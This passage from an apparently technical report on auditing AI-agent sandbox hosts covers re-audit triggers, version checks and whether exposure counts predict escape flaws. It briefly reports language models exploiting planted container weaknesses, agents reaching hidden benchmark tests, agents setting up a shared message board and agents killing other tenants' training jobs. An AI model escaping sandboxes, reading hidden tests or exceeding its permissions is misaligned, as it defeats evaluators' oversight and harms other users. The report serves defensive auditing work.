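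| Newly published flaw in a TCB component | Version check, boundary if that component fails |
| Different installation method | Versions of every component |
| New tool, tool server or credential | Inventory and boundary of everything it reaches |
| New model or harness | Recorded system calls, network use, planted-file tests |
| More sandboxes, or a different kind of task | Interference and memory |
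| New storage or caching setting | Page cache and journal |
| Tasks from a second company | The whole audit, including the exclusions |

Singh warns that a future debugging mount could bring back the leak in *DreamBench-SWE*, because the hidden tests are still on the host. Engineers may not think of such a mount as a security change, so the operator should run the planted-file test automatically whenever the mount list changes.

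The installation method can reverse a verdict. In an earlier version of their study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov concluded that Daytona would stay unpatched because they assumed its users installed Ubuntu's runc package. They changed the verdict to "current" after checking Daytona's installation instructions.

A newer version may also lack the fix, so the auditor has to check for the fix itself. The outdated Firecracker build in self-hosted e2b had not changed for 399 days. The e2b project published two newer builds in May 2026, but neither included the missing fix.

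The operator should also set an expiry date for the verdict, because researchers may later find flaws in the installed version of a program, as happened with the old version of Cloud Hypervisor in arrakis. Three months would be a reasonable start for the invented host, with an immediate check when a serious flaw in the kernel or runc becomes public.

### Whether the measurements predict real failures

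There is little public evidence that a host with better audit results will have fewer security failures. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that exposure matched published escape flaws at the extremes but not in between. gVisor had little exposure and no published escape flaws, while runc had a lot of exposure and the most flaws.

A small calculation shows how little four engines can establish. libkrun is missing because nobody has published a flaw in it.

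| Engine | Distinct host calls, heavy load | Published escape flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | 1 |
| Firecracker | 13 | 2 |
| gVisor | 41 | 0 |
| runc | 62 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four engines would match at least this well, so chance could easily produce this result. The number of published flaws is also a poor measure of real failures, since it depends on how hard people search.

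Using UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that language models could identify and exploit weaknesses deliberately added to container sandboxes. Their result does not show how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses.

Reported incidents somewhat support checking permissions and impact boundaries early. The leak in *DreamBench-SWE* came from files that the agents could reach, the OpenAI agents' message board came from a service they shared, and the stopped training jobs in *ClashBench* came from a permission to end other tenants' processes. None of these reports describes a flaw in the host kernel, but DeepSeek's kernel crashes show that the TCB matters too. We can't tell from these incidents which kind of failure is most common, because they are only the ones that somebody noticed and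 chose to publish.

The interference measurements are more directly connected to what they are meant to predict. They record slow tool calls, which are the failure that the speed claim rules out, so the main uncertainty is whether the replayed tasks resemble the live ones.

To test the other measurements properly, researchers would audit many hosts, leave them running, and have people who don't know the hosts' scores count failures over the following year. If 10% of poorly rated hosts and 5% of well-rated hosts had a failure, researchers would need about 435 hosts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

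A single operator can't run a study of that size but can compare each incident with the last audit. If the resource involved had no row in the audit, the inventory was incomplete. If the row was marked "passed", the test missed something or the system changed afterwards. If it was marked "failed" or "untested", the audit had identified the problem and nobody had dealt with it.
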